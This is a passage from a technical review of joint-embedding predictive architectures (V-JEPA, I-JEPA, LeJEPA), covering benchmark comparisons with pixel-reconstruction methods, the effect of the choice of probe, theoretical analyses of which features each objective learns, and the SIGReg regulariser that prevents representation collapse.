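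Meta credits V-JEPA's freedom to discard unpredictable information with making training 1.5 to 6 times as efficient. But in the controlled comparison, the network trained to predict pixels matched VideoMAE's 85.4% after fine-tuning, having processed about a third fewer clips, so some of the saving must come from the data or the rest of the training recipe.

V-JEPA's advantage grows when labels are scarce. Bardes and colleagues trained attentive probes on random subsets of the labelled videos, using frozen ViT-Huge encoders.

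| Share of the labels | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400: VideoMAE | 62.3% | 68.5% | 78.2% |
| Kinetics-400: V-JEPA | 67.0% | 72.1% | 80.2% |
| Something-Something-v2: VideoMAE | 41.4% | 48.1% | 60.5% |
| Something-Something-v2: V-JEPA | 51.9% | 57.5% | 67.3% |

On Kinetics-400, V-JEPA's lead grows from 2.0 points with 50% of the labels to 4.7 points with 5%, or about 29 videos per class. data2vec's advantage in speech also grew as labels became scarcer. The caveat about training data applies here too, and this comparison did not include the controlled pair of networks.

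### Video models against image models

V-JEPA's largest lead is over image encoders trained without video. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, has 1.1 billion weights and learned from 142 million images. OpenCLIP has 1.8 billion weights and learned to match images with captions. For the video tests, these encoders process each frame separately, and the attentive probe combines the results.

| Frozen encoder | Training data | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something-v2 | ImageNet |
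|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images | 83.4% | 50.6% | 86.2% |
| OpenCLIP | images and captions | 81.8% | 34.8% | 85.3% |
| I-JEPA, ViT-Huge, 512-pixel images | images | 79.7% | 50.0% | 84.4% |
| VideoMAE, ViT-Huge | video | 79.8% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| V-JEPA, ViT-Huge, 384-pixel frames | video | 81.9% | 72.2% | 77.4% |

On Something-Something-v2, V-JEPA is more than 21 points ahead of DINOv2, the best image encoder. Most of this lead comes from training on video, since VideoMAE, which predicts pixels in video, is almost 16 points ahead of DINOv2. I-JEPA, which predicts representations but trains on images, does no better than DINOv2.

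V-JEPA is almost nine points behind DINOv2 on ImageNet. Bardes and colleagues suspect this is because their videos are less varied than the images on the internet. They don't test this, and DINOv2 is also the larger network.

*Scaling 4D Representations* (Carreira, Gokay and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested how well frozen encoders capture motion and geometry by using them to track points and objects, estimate depth and work out how the camera moved. Every encoder had the same kind of attention-based readout. VideoMAE and V-JEPA both did well, while the image encoders did poorly on everything except depth.

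Carreira and colleagues chose pixels for their own models because training is more efficient when it needs no teacher and drops a fixed number of tokens. They hid 95% of the patches at random, without tubes or blocks, and trained networks of up to 22 billion weights on 170 million videos. Performance kept improving with size on all the tasks. They did not train a V-JEPA of that size, so it is unclear which target would do better there, but pixels evidently work for learning about motion.

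To see what V-JEPA's predictor fills in, Bardes and colleagues used a generator to turn its predicted representations into pictures, as in the I-JEPA study. The generated objects moved consistently with the visible part of the clip, and some stayed the same after passing behind something else. This evidence again consists of selected examples without a score. Meta acknowledged that V-JEPA works on clips of up to about ten seconds, far short of the long-range predictions in LeCun's proposal.

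### How much the probe decides

Switching from average pooling to attentive pooling raised V-JEPA's accuracy by 17 points on Kinetics-400 and by 16 points on Something-Something-v2, from 50.1% to 66.2%. Both gains are larger than any difference between predicting pixels and predicting representations in the controlled comparison.

An attentive probe learns a query vector $q$ and two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$. It gives each of the encoder's output vectors $s_i$ a weight, and adds up the weighted vectors:

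$$\sum_i a_i W_v s_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top W_k s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top W_k s_j)} .$$

A small network and a linear classifier then turn the sum into a label. Suppose only 20 of a clip's 1,568 tokens show the pen that someone is putting down. Averaging gives those 20 tokens 1.3% of the total weight, while an attentive probe can learn to give them most of it. V-JEPA's loss applies to separate patch vectors and does not encourage their average to be useful.

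The same is true of pixel prediction. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares probes on ImageNet for many published encoders. The results for three of them are below.

| Encoder | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-Base | 67.7% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| MAE, ViT-Large | 76.0% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| DINO, ViT-Base | 77.3% | 77.8% | 82.8% |

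DINO gains only half a point when the probe changes, because its summary vector already suits a linear probe. With ViT-Base, the change shrinks DINO's lead over MAE from 9.6 points to 2.2.

Linear probes are therefore unreliable for comparing methods that train patch vectors with methods that train a summary. They can also be misleading when both methods train patch vectors. I-JEPA's ViT-Large beat MAE's by 1.5 points with a linear probe, and MAE gains 3.3 points with an attentive probe. I-JEPA would presumably gain too, but without that test it is unclear which would score higher.

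On video, the change of probe seems to have helped both targets about equally. VideoMAE's accuracy on Kinetics-400 rose from 52.5% to 69.4%, about the same 17-point gain as V-JEPA's, assuming both VideoMAE scores come from one clip per video. V-JEPA's lead stayed at about four points.

The attentive probe that Bardes and colleagues use is about as complex as a full transformer layer, so some of its accuracy reflects what the probe learned from the labels. It can also do slightly worse than a linear probe when the encoder already has a good summary vector. On ImageNet, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 86.5% with a linear probe to 86.2% with an attentive one, and OpenCLIP's fell from 86.2% to 85.3%. An attentive probe comes closer than a linear probe to measuring how much information the features contain, rather than how easy that information is to use.

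## Theory, 2024–2026: when predicting representations beats reconstructing inputs

Experiments disagree on how much the choice of target matters, and LeCun's informal argument about leaves and ripples doesn't establish how much better predicting representations should be, or when reconstructing inputs should work better instead. Since 2024, several groups have proved results on these questions, mostly for networks simple enough to solve with algebra.

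### What a deep linear network learns

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, compared predicting representations with reconstructing inputs in linear networks. The encoder is a product of $L$ weight matrices, and one more matrix serves as the predictor or decoder. The input $x$ (the visible part) and the target $y$ (the hidden part) consist of separate features. The reconstruction network, a stand-in for MAE, predicts $y$ itself. The JEPA predicts the encoder's representation of $y$, with a stop-gradient but no moving average.

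Two numbers describe each feature. The covariance $\lambda$ measures how strongly its visible and hidden values vary together, so it is large for features with large swings. The regression coefficient $\rho$ is $\lambda$ divided by the variance of the visible value, and it gives the best guess: if $\rho = 0.9$ and the visible value is 2, the best guess at the hidden value is 1.8. Let $w$ be the weight the encoder gives the feature. Under gradient descent with very small steps, it changes at the rate

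$$\text{reconstruction: } \dot w = \lambda\Big(w^{2-1/L} - \frac{w^3}{\rho}\Big), \qquad \text{JEPA: } \dot w = \lambda\Big(w^{3-1/L} - \frac{w^3}{\rho}\Big).$$

The equations differ by one factor of $w$ in the growth term. A pixel target has a fixed size, but a JEPA's target passes through the encoder, so a feature with a small weight also has a small target and produces only a weak gradient.

All the layers start equally strong, and Littwin and colleagues prove that they stay equally strong during training. A JEPA's predictor must turn $w$ times the visible value into $w$ times the hidden value. The $w$ cancels, so the best predictor multiplies by $\rho$. Each of the $L$ encoder layers is as strong as the predictor, so the encoder ends at $w = \rho^L$. In reconstruction, the encoder and decoder together must multiply by $\rho$, so each of the $L+1$ layers multiplies by $\rho^{1/(L+1)}$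 and the encoder ends at $w = \rho^{L/(L+1)}$.

Depth therefore matters a great deal for a JEPA and hardly at all for reconstruction. With 12 layers, a JEPA gives a weight of 0.28 to a feature with $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.014 to one with $\rho = 0.7$, while reconstruction gives them 0.91 and 0.72. In very deep networks, the JEPA would keep little besides the most predictable feature. Encoders used in practice have dozens of layers and still keep many features, so the theoretical model overstates the effect. Residual connections are one likely reason for the difference.

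The JEPA equation also implies that a predictable feature with a tiny weight grows, because the rate is positive whenever $w$ lies between zero and $\rho^L$. Grill and colleagues had guessed that the collapsed state is unstable, and in this model it is, even without a moving average.

### Which features come first

Networks trained with the two objectives can learn the same features in opposite orders. Littwin and colleagues simulated this with five-layer linear networks trained on 100 features. When $\lambda$ and $\rho$ rose together, both networks learned the features with the largest covariance first. When $\rho$ fell as $\lambda$ rose, the reconstruction network kept this order, but the JEPA reversed it and learned the most predictable features first. If training stops early, the two encoders could have learned quite different features.

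According to the formulas, this reversal happens only if the encoder is deep, the starting weights aren't too small, and the features' covariances aren't too far apart. For both objectives, the main term in the time it takes to learn a feature depends on $\lambda$ alone. In a JEPA, $\rho$ enters through a correction proportional to $\epsilon^{1/L}$, where $\epsilon$ is the weight at the start. If two features have the same covariance but one has $\rho = 0.9$ and the other $\rho = 0.6$, and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the correction makes the less predictable one take 0.8% longer to learn in a two-layer encoder and about 10% longer in a five-layer one.

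Littwin and colleagues also worked out $\lambda$ and $\rho$ for two kinds of data. In the first, each "video" is a set of images that flicker independently, with noise, and the task is to predict the next frame. A feature can then have a high covariance and a low regression coefficient, so reconstruction and JEPA can learn features in different orders. The second is a still image with pixels masked at random. Here $\lambda$ and $\rho$ both rise with the strength of a feature, so reconstruction and JEPA learn features in the same order. Taken at face value, this implies that predicting representations has a bigger advantage on video than on photographs. The V-JEPA comparison doesn't support this, since predicting pixels and predicting representations tied on its test of motion.

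### A worked example

Suppose each training pair consists of a target $y$ and a copy $x$, which is $y$ plus random noise. The input has two features. Feature A is weak but predictable, like the position of a person walking past a lake. Feature B is strong but unpredictable, like the glitter on the water. Both encoders have two layers, and every weight $w$ starts at 0.01.

| | A: position | B: glitter |
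|---|---|---|
| Variance in the target, $s$ | 0.9 | 10 |
| Variance the disturbance adds, $a$ | 0.1 | 40 |
| Covariance, $\lambda = s$ | 0.9 | 10 |
| Regression coefficient, $\rho = s/(s+a)$ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction: time for $w$ to reach 0.1 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Reconstruction: final $w$ | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| JEPA: time for $w$ to reach 0.1 | 850 | never |
| JEPA: final $w$ | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Reconstruction learns the glitter (B) about ten times sooner than the position (A). At the end of training, glitter accounts for 87% of the variance of reconstruction's representation, because it has 50 times the position's variance in the input. Glitter accounts for 11% in the JEPA, where its weight also grows first but stops at 0.04, and the position's weight overtakes it. The JEPA learns far more slowly in the same arbitrary time units, because its targets start out as small as its weights.

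Both networks keep all the information, so a linear probe with unlimited labels would score the same on either encoder. It could multiply B's tiny value back up, or ignore the glitter in the reconstruction network. The scores differ when labels are scarce or when the classifier can't rescale freely. This fits the experiments, where latent targets help most with few labels (data2vec on speech, V-JEPA on video) and fine-tuning removes most of the difference.

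### Irrelevant features, and alterations that match them

The example assumes that the glitter is irrelevant. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) builds that assumption into its data. A few directions of the input carry everything a later task needs, and the rest carry noise. This noise is part of the image, like a cluttered background, so it stays the same each time the network processes the image unless the alteration (cropping, blurring or added noise) disturbs it.

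They compare a linear autoencoder, which restores the original from an altered copy, with a linear encoder that gives two altered copies matching representations. A constraint keeps the second encoder's outputs varied and uncorrelated, so it can't collapse. Both problems have exact solutions. Each objective gives every direction a score and keeps the $k$ directions that score highest:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{s}{\sqrt{s+a}}, \qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{s}{s+a},$$

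where $s$ is the variance of the direction in the data and $a$ is the variance the alteration adds. The joint-embedding score is the regression coefficient from the worked example, so only predictability counts. The reconstruction score is the same coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of the altered input, so loudness counts too.

With room for only one feature, joint embedding keeps position, which scores 0.9 against 0.2 for glitter, while reconstruction keeps glitter, which scores 1.41 against 0.9 for position. The alteration adds a variance of 40 to the glitter. Joint embedding drops the glitter when the added variance is above 1.1, but reconstruction would drop it only above 113.

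If the glitter is instead faint, with a variance of 0.5, and the alteration doesn't change it, reconstruction gives it a score of 0.71 and correctly keeps position. Joint embedding gives it the maximum score of 1, because it is identical in both copies, and keeps the glitter, so reconstruction is better here. With a single important feature, the better method switches exactly where the irrelevant feature is as strong as the important one. With several important features, Van Assel and colleagues prove that reconstruction tolerates a worse-chosen alteration than joint embedding does if every irrelevant feature is below a certain strength, and that the reverse holds if every one is above it.

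More data doesn't solve the problem for either method. With enough examples, a network trained on labels learns to ignore the noise, because images with the same label have different noise. Without labels, a network can learn that a background is irrelevant only from how the images are altered.

### How the predictions hold up

Van Assel and colleagues tested the predictions in linear networks by adding artificial noise to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and to three other datasets, and the predictions held. Reconstruction found the right features with almost any alteration when the noise was weak, but failed under strong noise unless the alteration closely matched the noise. Joint embedding needed a moderate match in both cases.

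For deep networks, they trained BYOL, DINO and MAE on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, corrupting every image in a fixed way. The table shows linear-probe accuracy at the mildest and most severe levels of corruption.

| | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 |
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 |
| MAE | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 |

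As predicted, MAE loses more accuracy than the other methods, about 25% of its accuracy on average, against 11% for DINO and 12% for BYOL. But the test uses a linear probe, which puts MAE at a disadvantage anyway. MAE also trails at the mildest level in all three columns, so reconstruction doesn't win with any deep network in the study. Van Assel and colleagues would say that ordinary photographs already contain plenty of irrelevant detail, which may be true but makes the low-noise half of the theory hard to test on photographs.

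The claim about matching alterations has better support. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they corrupted the training images and added a little of the same corruption to the alterations. With heavy fog, this raised VICReg's accuracy from 43.5% to 70.9%. Across the combinations they tried, it helped VICReg in 85%, SimCLR in 67.5% and BYOL in 60%.

None of these networks is a JEPA. The theory has no masks and no predictor, and its alterations add noise, whereas a mask removes part of the input. The theory fits masking worst. Xie and Alanwar found that latent prediction tolerates a poorly chosen mask less well than pixel prediction does, the opposite of what the theory implies if photographs are the high-noise case. They traced this sensitivity to the moving teacher, which the linear theory replaces with a fixed constraint. LeJEPA, a JEPA with an explicit constraint of this kind, comes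 closer to the theory's conditions.

Littwin and colleagues tested I-JEPA itself, alongside MAE, on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They made one filtered copy with only the high-variance components and another with only the low-variance ones, then measured how closely each encoder's representations of the filtered images matched its representations of the unfiltered ones. Throughout training, I-JEPA's representations matched more closely than MAE's on the low-variance copy and less closely on the high-variance copy, as the theory predicts. They didn't report accuracy, and they trained both methods with MAE-style random masks, which are known to work poorly for JEPAs.

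Pixel training does better on some tasks, such as counting objects in Clevr, where MAE beat I-JEPA. Both theories can explain that result. Whether a hidden block contains another small cube is hard to predict from the rest of the scene, so a JEPA would give it little weight. Clevr's computer-generated scenes also have plain backgrounds, which puts them closer to the low-noise case. On species recognition in natural photographs, I-JEPA was well ahead of MAE, which also fits the theories. But these explanations came after the results, and the two encoders were level at judging distance on the same Clevr scenes.

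Like LeCun's argument, the theorems also don't explain which features matter. Littwin and colleagues rank features by predictability without reference to a task, and Van Assel and colleagues assume which features matter. In most videos, the most predictable feature is a still background, which a JEPA would learn whether or not it is useful. Littwin and colleagues warn that JEPAs may be vulnerable to such slow or spurious features. Text may contain less noise for a latent target to discard, since most words in a sentence matter, but neither group tested language.

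### A bound for planning

In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how a world model's training errors lead to bad plans. Their model encodes the current observation as $k$ numbers and predicts the representation of the next observation from those numbers and an action. The planner searches for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the representation of a goal. The regret is the probability of reaching the goal with the best possible actions minus the probability with the chosen ones.

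For each action, imagine a table with a row for every current state and a column for every next state. Each entry records how often the pair occurs, scaled by how common the two states are. Cui and colleagues prove that training a JEPA, with an added term that pushes unrelated representations apart, amounts to approximating this table with one of rank $k$. Their error is the part of the table that $k$ dimensions can't capture:

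$$\sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the table's singular values, the strengths of its independent patterns, in decreasing order. If they are 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, a two-dimensional representation leaves an error of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. For a single step, the regret is at most a constant times the square root of the training error. For $T$ steps the bound is $T$ times larger.

Learning from a limited sample adds a second error, the sampling error, which grows with $k$, so larger representations need more data. Smaller ones have more approximation error because they miss some of the dynamics. Cui and colleagues treat predicting the raw input as the extreme case, where $k$ is as large as possible, the approximation error is zero and the sampling error is largest. On this account, latent prediction does better than input prediction when a moderate number of dimensions can hold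 everything the plan depends on.

The trade-off is sensible, but the assumptions behind the theorems weaken it. The bound for several steps requires each action to have exactly one possible outcome, so every nonzero singular value of the table equals 1. With 1,000 possible next states and $k = 100$, the error is 900, and no small representation is nearly as good as a large one. This bound therefore excludes the cases where the trade-off would favour a compact representation. The bound for limited samples also contains a constant that, as defined, is at least 1. Regret can't exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out when starts and goals come from the same distribution.

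The extra loss term seems harmless in practice. Cui and colleagues added it to LeWorldModel, a JEPA trained from pixels to plan in simple simulated environments, and success rates rose by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points in three environments. Each figure comes from 150 trials, so gains this small are hard to distinguish from no change.

They also compared two models with the same architecture, one predicting the future representation and the other the future observation, on a simulated task in which a planner pushes a point towards a goal. The observation contained the point's position and velocity, distorted copies of these, and pure noise. The models did about equally well on short tasks. On the longest tasks, which needed about 25 decisions, the observation model fell well behind as the "noise level" rose. However, that level is the weight the reconstruction loss puts on the noise, so raising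 it handicaps only the observation model, and a sensible engineer would lower it. The experiment shows that planning gets worse when the model uses capacity on noise, but not how often real reconstruction models do this.

In another of their experiments, on a pushing task, a world model that predicted features from layers 3 and 12 of its image encoder succeeded in 77.3% of trials, compared with 64.0% for layer 12 alone. Using layer 12 twice, to match the size of the two-layer version, gave 68.0%. data2vec had also done better with targets from several layers, so the final layer probably lacks some information that earlier layers contain.

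### JEPA as a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model assumes that a hidden state produces each observation in a sequence. The state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current value. For example, the state might be whether a car is driving or stopped, and the observations might be blurry camera frames. Huang (2026), in *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, matches the parts of this model to the parts of a JEPA that predicts the future. The encoder turns past frames into a belief about the current state, and the predictor moves that belief forward in time. The step that produces an observation from the state corresponds to a decoder, which a JEPA doesn't need.

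The match requires a JEPA that outputs probabilities. In the simplest version, the representation is a probability for each of $K$ states and the predictor is a table of transition probabilities. Suppose that at each step a driving car keeps driving with probability 0.9 and a stopped car starts with probability 0.2. If the car is certainly driving now, its probabilities of driving and being stopped are (1, 0). One step later they are (0.9, 0.1), and two steps later (0.83, 0.17), since $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$. Predicting two steps at once gives the same answer as predicting one step twice, which an ordinary predictor network doesn't guarantee.

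This version also handles LeCun's fork in the road. The predictor can assign a probability of one half to each branch, whereas a network trained with squared error has to output a point between them. Huang shows that the ordinary JEPA is the special case in which every distribution shrinks to a single point, so it can't represent alternative outcomes.

Huang distinguishes four levels of match, from a similar sequence of computations to the same model trained with the same objective. A JEPA reaches the higher levels only if it has a well-defined way to produce observations and its encoder's beliefs agree with those given by Bayes' rule. The last level also requires training to maximise the probability of the observed sequence, which standard JEPA training doesn't do. This requirement brings reconstruction back, because a model that assigns probabilities to frames must account for the glitter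 as well as the walker.

If training rewards only the prediction of the next state, a model can predict perfectly by mapping every input to the same state, which is collapse again. Huang's version limits how much the state records about the past, then checks whether older frames still help to predict what comes next. If they do, the state is missing information needed for the prediction.

Huang supports the theory with small controlled experiments, including one on a synthetic process whose true states are known, and not with large image or video encoders. V-JEPA falls outside the theory because its representations are single points and it fills in blocks that last for a whole clip instead of stepping forward in time. Its teacher also processes the entire clip at once, so the target for one moment contains information about later ones.

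## LeJEPA, 2025–2026: preventing collapse with an explicit constraint

A constant encoder can minimise the loss of I-JEPA or V-JEPA, so both rely on a predictor, a stop-gradient and a slowly updated teacher to prevent collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaced all three with one extra loss term, which penalises batches of representations that aren't distributed like a standard Gaussian. This made training simpler and more stable, but the resulting image encoders have not outperformed the best teacher-based ones, and later work found that the new term enforces the Gaussian distribution only weakly.

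### How the moving average fails

data2vec and the speech JEPA of Ioannides and colleagues both collapsed under some training settings. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, explain why such settings matter. They analysed the training equations close to the collapsed state, where one effect drives the representations away from collapse and another makes them decay back towards it. The strength of the predictor, the share of the input that is hidden and the speed of the teacher all shift the boundary between the two outcomes. Tests on more than 800 configurations of a JEPA for tabular data confirmed the boundary.

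Collapse can also be partial. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026), a study of brain recordings, checks for two failures besides total collapse: some dimensions of the representation stop varying, or the loss explodes after a collapse. Researchers often detect the first failure with the effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a set of representations uses.

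The training loss can't reliably detect collapse, since a low value may only mean that the targets have become easy. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) therefore tests for collapse by training a linear probe on the frozen encoder, and also reports the effective rank. Both measures are needed, because one of its comparison models failed mainly through low rank, while another had a reasonable rank but a probe score near zero. Balestriero and LeCun add that the loss of recent JEPAs is a poor guide to accuracy and may not fall steadily, so choosing between two training runs requires labelled data.

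### VICReg's penalties inside I-JEPA

LeCun's 2022 proposal had recommended explicit penalties from the start. They come from *VICReg* (2021), by Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun, which adds two terms to the usual distance between views. For a batch of representations with $d$ numbers each, the terms are

$$v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)+\epsilon}\Big), \qquad c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2,$$

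where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between numbers $i$ and $j$ across the batch. The variance term $v$ is positive whenever a number's standard deviation falls below 1. The covariance term $c$ is positive whenever two numbers rise and fall together.

In a batch of one cat, (0.9, 0.1), and one truck, (0.1, 0.9), each number has a standard deviation of 0.57, so $v$ is 0.43. The covariance is −0.32, so $c$ is 0.10. A constant encoder has a $v$ of almost 1 but a $c$ of zero, because numbers that never change have no covariance.

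Mo and Tong (2024), in *Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, added these penalties to I-JEPA while keeping its teacher. They also added VICReg's third term, the distance between views, to align the average representations of different masked blocks of one image. The table shows linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet for a ViT-Base.

| | 100 passes over the data | 600 passes |
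|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 63.7% | 72.9% |
| with the alignment term only | 67.6% | 73.2% |
| with variance and covariance terms | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| with all three | 69.5% | 73.7% |

The I-JEPA baseline hadn't collapsed, although Mo and Tong present their method as a cure for collapse. The penalties mostly made it learn faster, adding almost six points after 100 passes through the data but less than one after 600. The alignment term, which does nothing to prevent collapse, added nearly four points by itself early in training.

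VICReg's variance and covariance penalties can also be zero when all the embeddings lie on two lines. Suppose each image's embedding is $(g, g)$ or $(g, -g)$ with equal probability, where $g$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. The points form an X, but each coordinate has variance 1 and the covariance between them is zero. Balestriero and LeCun use a similar shape to argue for constraining the whole distribution of embeddings.

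### Why a Gaussian?

Balestriero and LeCun ask which distribution of representations would make an encoder most useful when its future tasks are unknown. They hold the total variance of the representations fixed and study simple predictors trained on the frozen encoder.

LeJEPA proves that embeddings used by a linear probe should have equal variance in all directions. Linear probes usually include a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the learned effect of low-variance features the most. Suppose one encoder has two features with variance 1 each, and another has features with variances 1.8 and 0.2. With a moderate penalty (a tenth of the number of examples), the probe recovers 91% of the true effect of either feature in the first encoder. In the second, it recovers 95% for the high-variance feature and 67% for the low-variance one. The second encoder is therefore worse if the label depends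 on the low-variance feature and slightly better if it depends on the high-variance one, so equal variances are best only for guarding against the worst case.

They also prove that without the penalty, the probe's weights vary more from one training set to the next when the variances are unequal. This matters less than it seems to, because rescaling a feature changes its weight in the opposite proportion and leaves the predictions of an unpenalised linear regression unchanged.

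Equal variances don't by themselves require a Gaussian. That part of the argument comes from predictors that average the labels of nearby training examples. If the data are denser on one side of a test point, more of its neighbours come from that side and pull the average towards their labels. For small neighbourhoods, the resulting error grows with

$$J(p) = \int \frac{\|\nabla p(z)\|^2}{p(z)}\,dz,$$

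which measures how steeply the density $p$ changes relative to its height. Among distributions with the same total variance, $J$ is smallest for the isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud that looks the same from every direction.

The proof assumes that every direction is equally likely to matter for the later task. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026), which extends the method to sound and video, shows that the best target changes if tasks tend to involve both kinds of data together. Real tasks on photographs also have structure, so an encoder trained for them might do better by giving more room to common, useful features.

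### SIGReg, step by step

LeJEPA trains on crops, as DINO does. The standard set-up takes two large crops and six small ones from each image, and a single encoder, followed by a small projection network, turns each crop into a vector $z_{n,v}$ for image $n$ and crop $v$. With $B$ images, $V$ crops and $\mu_n$ as the average vector of the image's large crops, the loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{BV}\sum_{n,v}\|\mu_n - z_{n,v}\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v}\mathrm{SIGReg}(z_{1,v},\dots,z_{B,v}).$$

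The first part of the loss pulls the representations of an image's crops together, and the second, sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), keeps the batch's representations spread out. The default weight $\lambda$ is 0.05. Under the first section's comparison, LeJEPA is joint embedding rather than masked prediction, because it doesn't hide a block or tell a predictor where one was. Balestriero and LeCun define a JEPA more broadly and argue that a predictor is justified only when the views differ in information, for example when a robot acts between them.

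Testing directly whether thousands of vectors follow a Gaussian in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so SIGReg tests many one-dimensional projections of the batch instead. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are identical if their projections match in every direction.

1. Draw $M$ random directions, each a vector $a_m$ of length one. The recommended number is 1,024, with new directions at every training step.
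2. Project each representation onto each direction by taking the dot product $h = a_m^\top z$. Each direction now has $N$ ordinary numbers, one per image in the batch.
3. For each direction, compute the empirical characteristic function, $\hat\varphi_m(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{i t h_n}$. This turns every number into an arrow of length one, rotated by an angle of $t$ times the number, and averages the arrows. If the numbers are all equal, the arrows line up and their average has length 1. If the numbers are spread out, the arrows partly cancel.
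4. Compare the result with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the value for a standard Gaussian, at 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5. Square the differences, weight them by $w(t)$, which is largest near zero, and add them up. This is the Epps–Pulley test, a standard statistical test for a Gaussian.
5. Average over the directions:

$$\mathrm{SIGReg} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} N\int w(t)\,\big|\hat\varphi_m(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\,dt.$$

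Suppose a batch has four images. A collapsed encoder projects them all to 0. At $t=1$, the average arrow has length 1, compared with 0.61 for a Gaussian, and the penalty, which combines all values of $t$, is 1.64. A better encoder projects the images to −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15. The average arrow at $t=1$ then has length 0.68, and the penalty is 0.03.

Real batches are less evenly spaced. Numbers drawn at random from a Gaussian have an average penalty of 1.06 at any batch size, while the penalty for total collapse grows with the batch. For 256 images, the collapse penalty is 105, about a hundred times the Gaussian average.

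The computation for the constraint grows in proportion to the batch size. On a V100, an older GPU, it took 0.5 milliseconds for 512 representations and 512 directions, and 6 milliseconds for 8,192 representations. The constraint's gradient is bounded, so a few extreme values can't destabilise training. Drawing 16 new directions at each step worked better than using thousands of fixed ones.

### What training without a teacher achieved

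Balestriero and LeCun used LeJEPA to train about 50 small networks from eight families on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Every network reached a linear-probe accuracy between 91.5% and 95%. I-JEPA, by contrast, needs a transformer, because its encoder must process an arbitrary subset of patches.

On 100 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 trained with LeJEPA reached 83.9% accuracy without a predictor or a teacher, and adding either changed the score by less than half a point. For a ViT-Small, however, using a moving average of the encoder as the teacher that produces the targets raised accuracy from 81.1% to 84.1%. So LeJEPA doesn't need a teacher to avoid collapse, but transformers can still benefit from one. This fits Caron and colleagues' explanation that an averaged teacher gives better targets than the student could produce.

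The next table compares linear-probe accuracy on the full ImageNet. The iBOT and DINO scores are those listed in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026).

| Method | Network | Passes over the data | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ViT-Base | 400 | 78.2% |
| iBOT | ViT-Base | 400 | 79.8% |
| I-JEPA | ViT-Large | 600 | 77.5% |
| I-JEPA | ViT-Huge | 300 | 79.3% |
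| LeJEPA | ViT-Large | 100 | 77.1% |
| LeJEPA | ViT-Huge | 100 | 79% |

LeJEPA roughly matches I-JEPA at each size with fewer passes over the data, but needs a much larger network than DINO or iBOT to reach the same accuracy. The number of passes understates LeJEPA's computation, because each pass processes eight or more crops per image. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, estimate that 600 passes of their I-JEPA variant put about 2.4 times as many tokens through the encoder as LeJEPA's 100, so 100 passes of LeJEPA process about as many tokens as 250 of theirs. Their variant keeps the moving-average teacher and gives the predictor a random variable for the content of the hidden region, much like the $z$ in LeCun's proposal. It reached 78.3% with a ViT-Large in a single run.

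Balestriero and LeCun also claim that LeJEPA consistently outperforms I-JEPA when the frozen encoders are tested on other datasets. With all the labels, LeJEPA's ViT-Large averaged 79.5% over eight datasets and I-JEPA's ViT-Huge averaged 78.5%. But with one label per class, I-JEPA was ahead, 30.2% to 29.6%. An improved I-JEPA that adds randomness to the position information beat LeJEPA's ViT-Large at every number of labels tested.

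LeJEPA did better on data unlike ordinary photographs. Balestriero and LeCun trained a ResNet-34 from scratch on 11,000 galaxy images, and its frozen features reached 78.2% on classifying galaxy shapes. The small version of DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, reached 71.4% after training on far more images of ordinary scenes. On CIFAR-100, whose everyday objects resemble ImageNet's, training from scratch reached only 70.4%, against 86.9% for a large I-JEPA. Few labs could tune a teacher-based recipe for every small scientific dataset, so a method that works with its default settings is useful for such data even if it sets no record on ImageNet.

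There is less evidence that LeJEPA works at the largest scale. Balestriero and LeCun report a smooth training curve for a network with 1.8 billion weights, but their largest dataset was ImageNet, about a hundredth the size of DINOv2's training set.

### A loss that tracks accuracy

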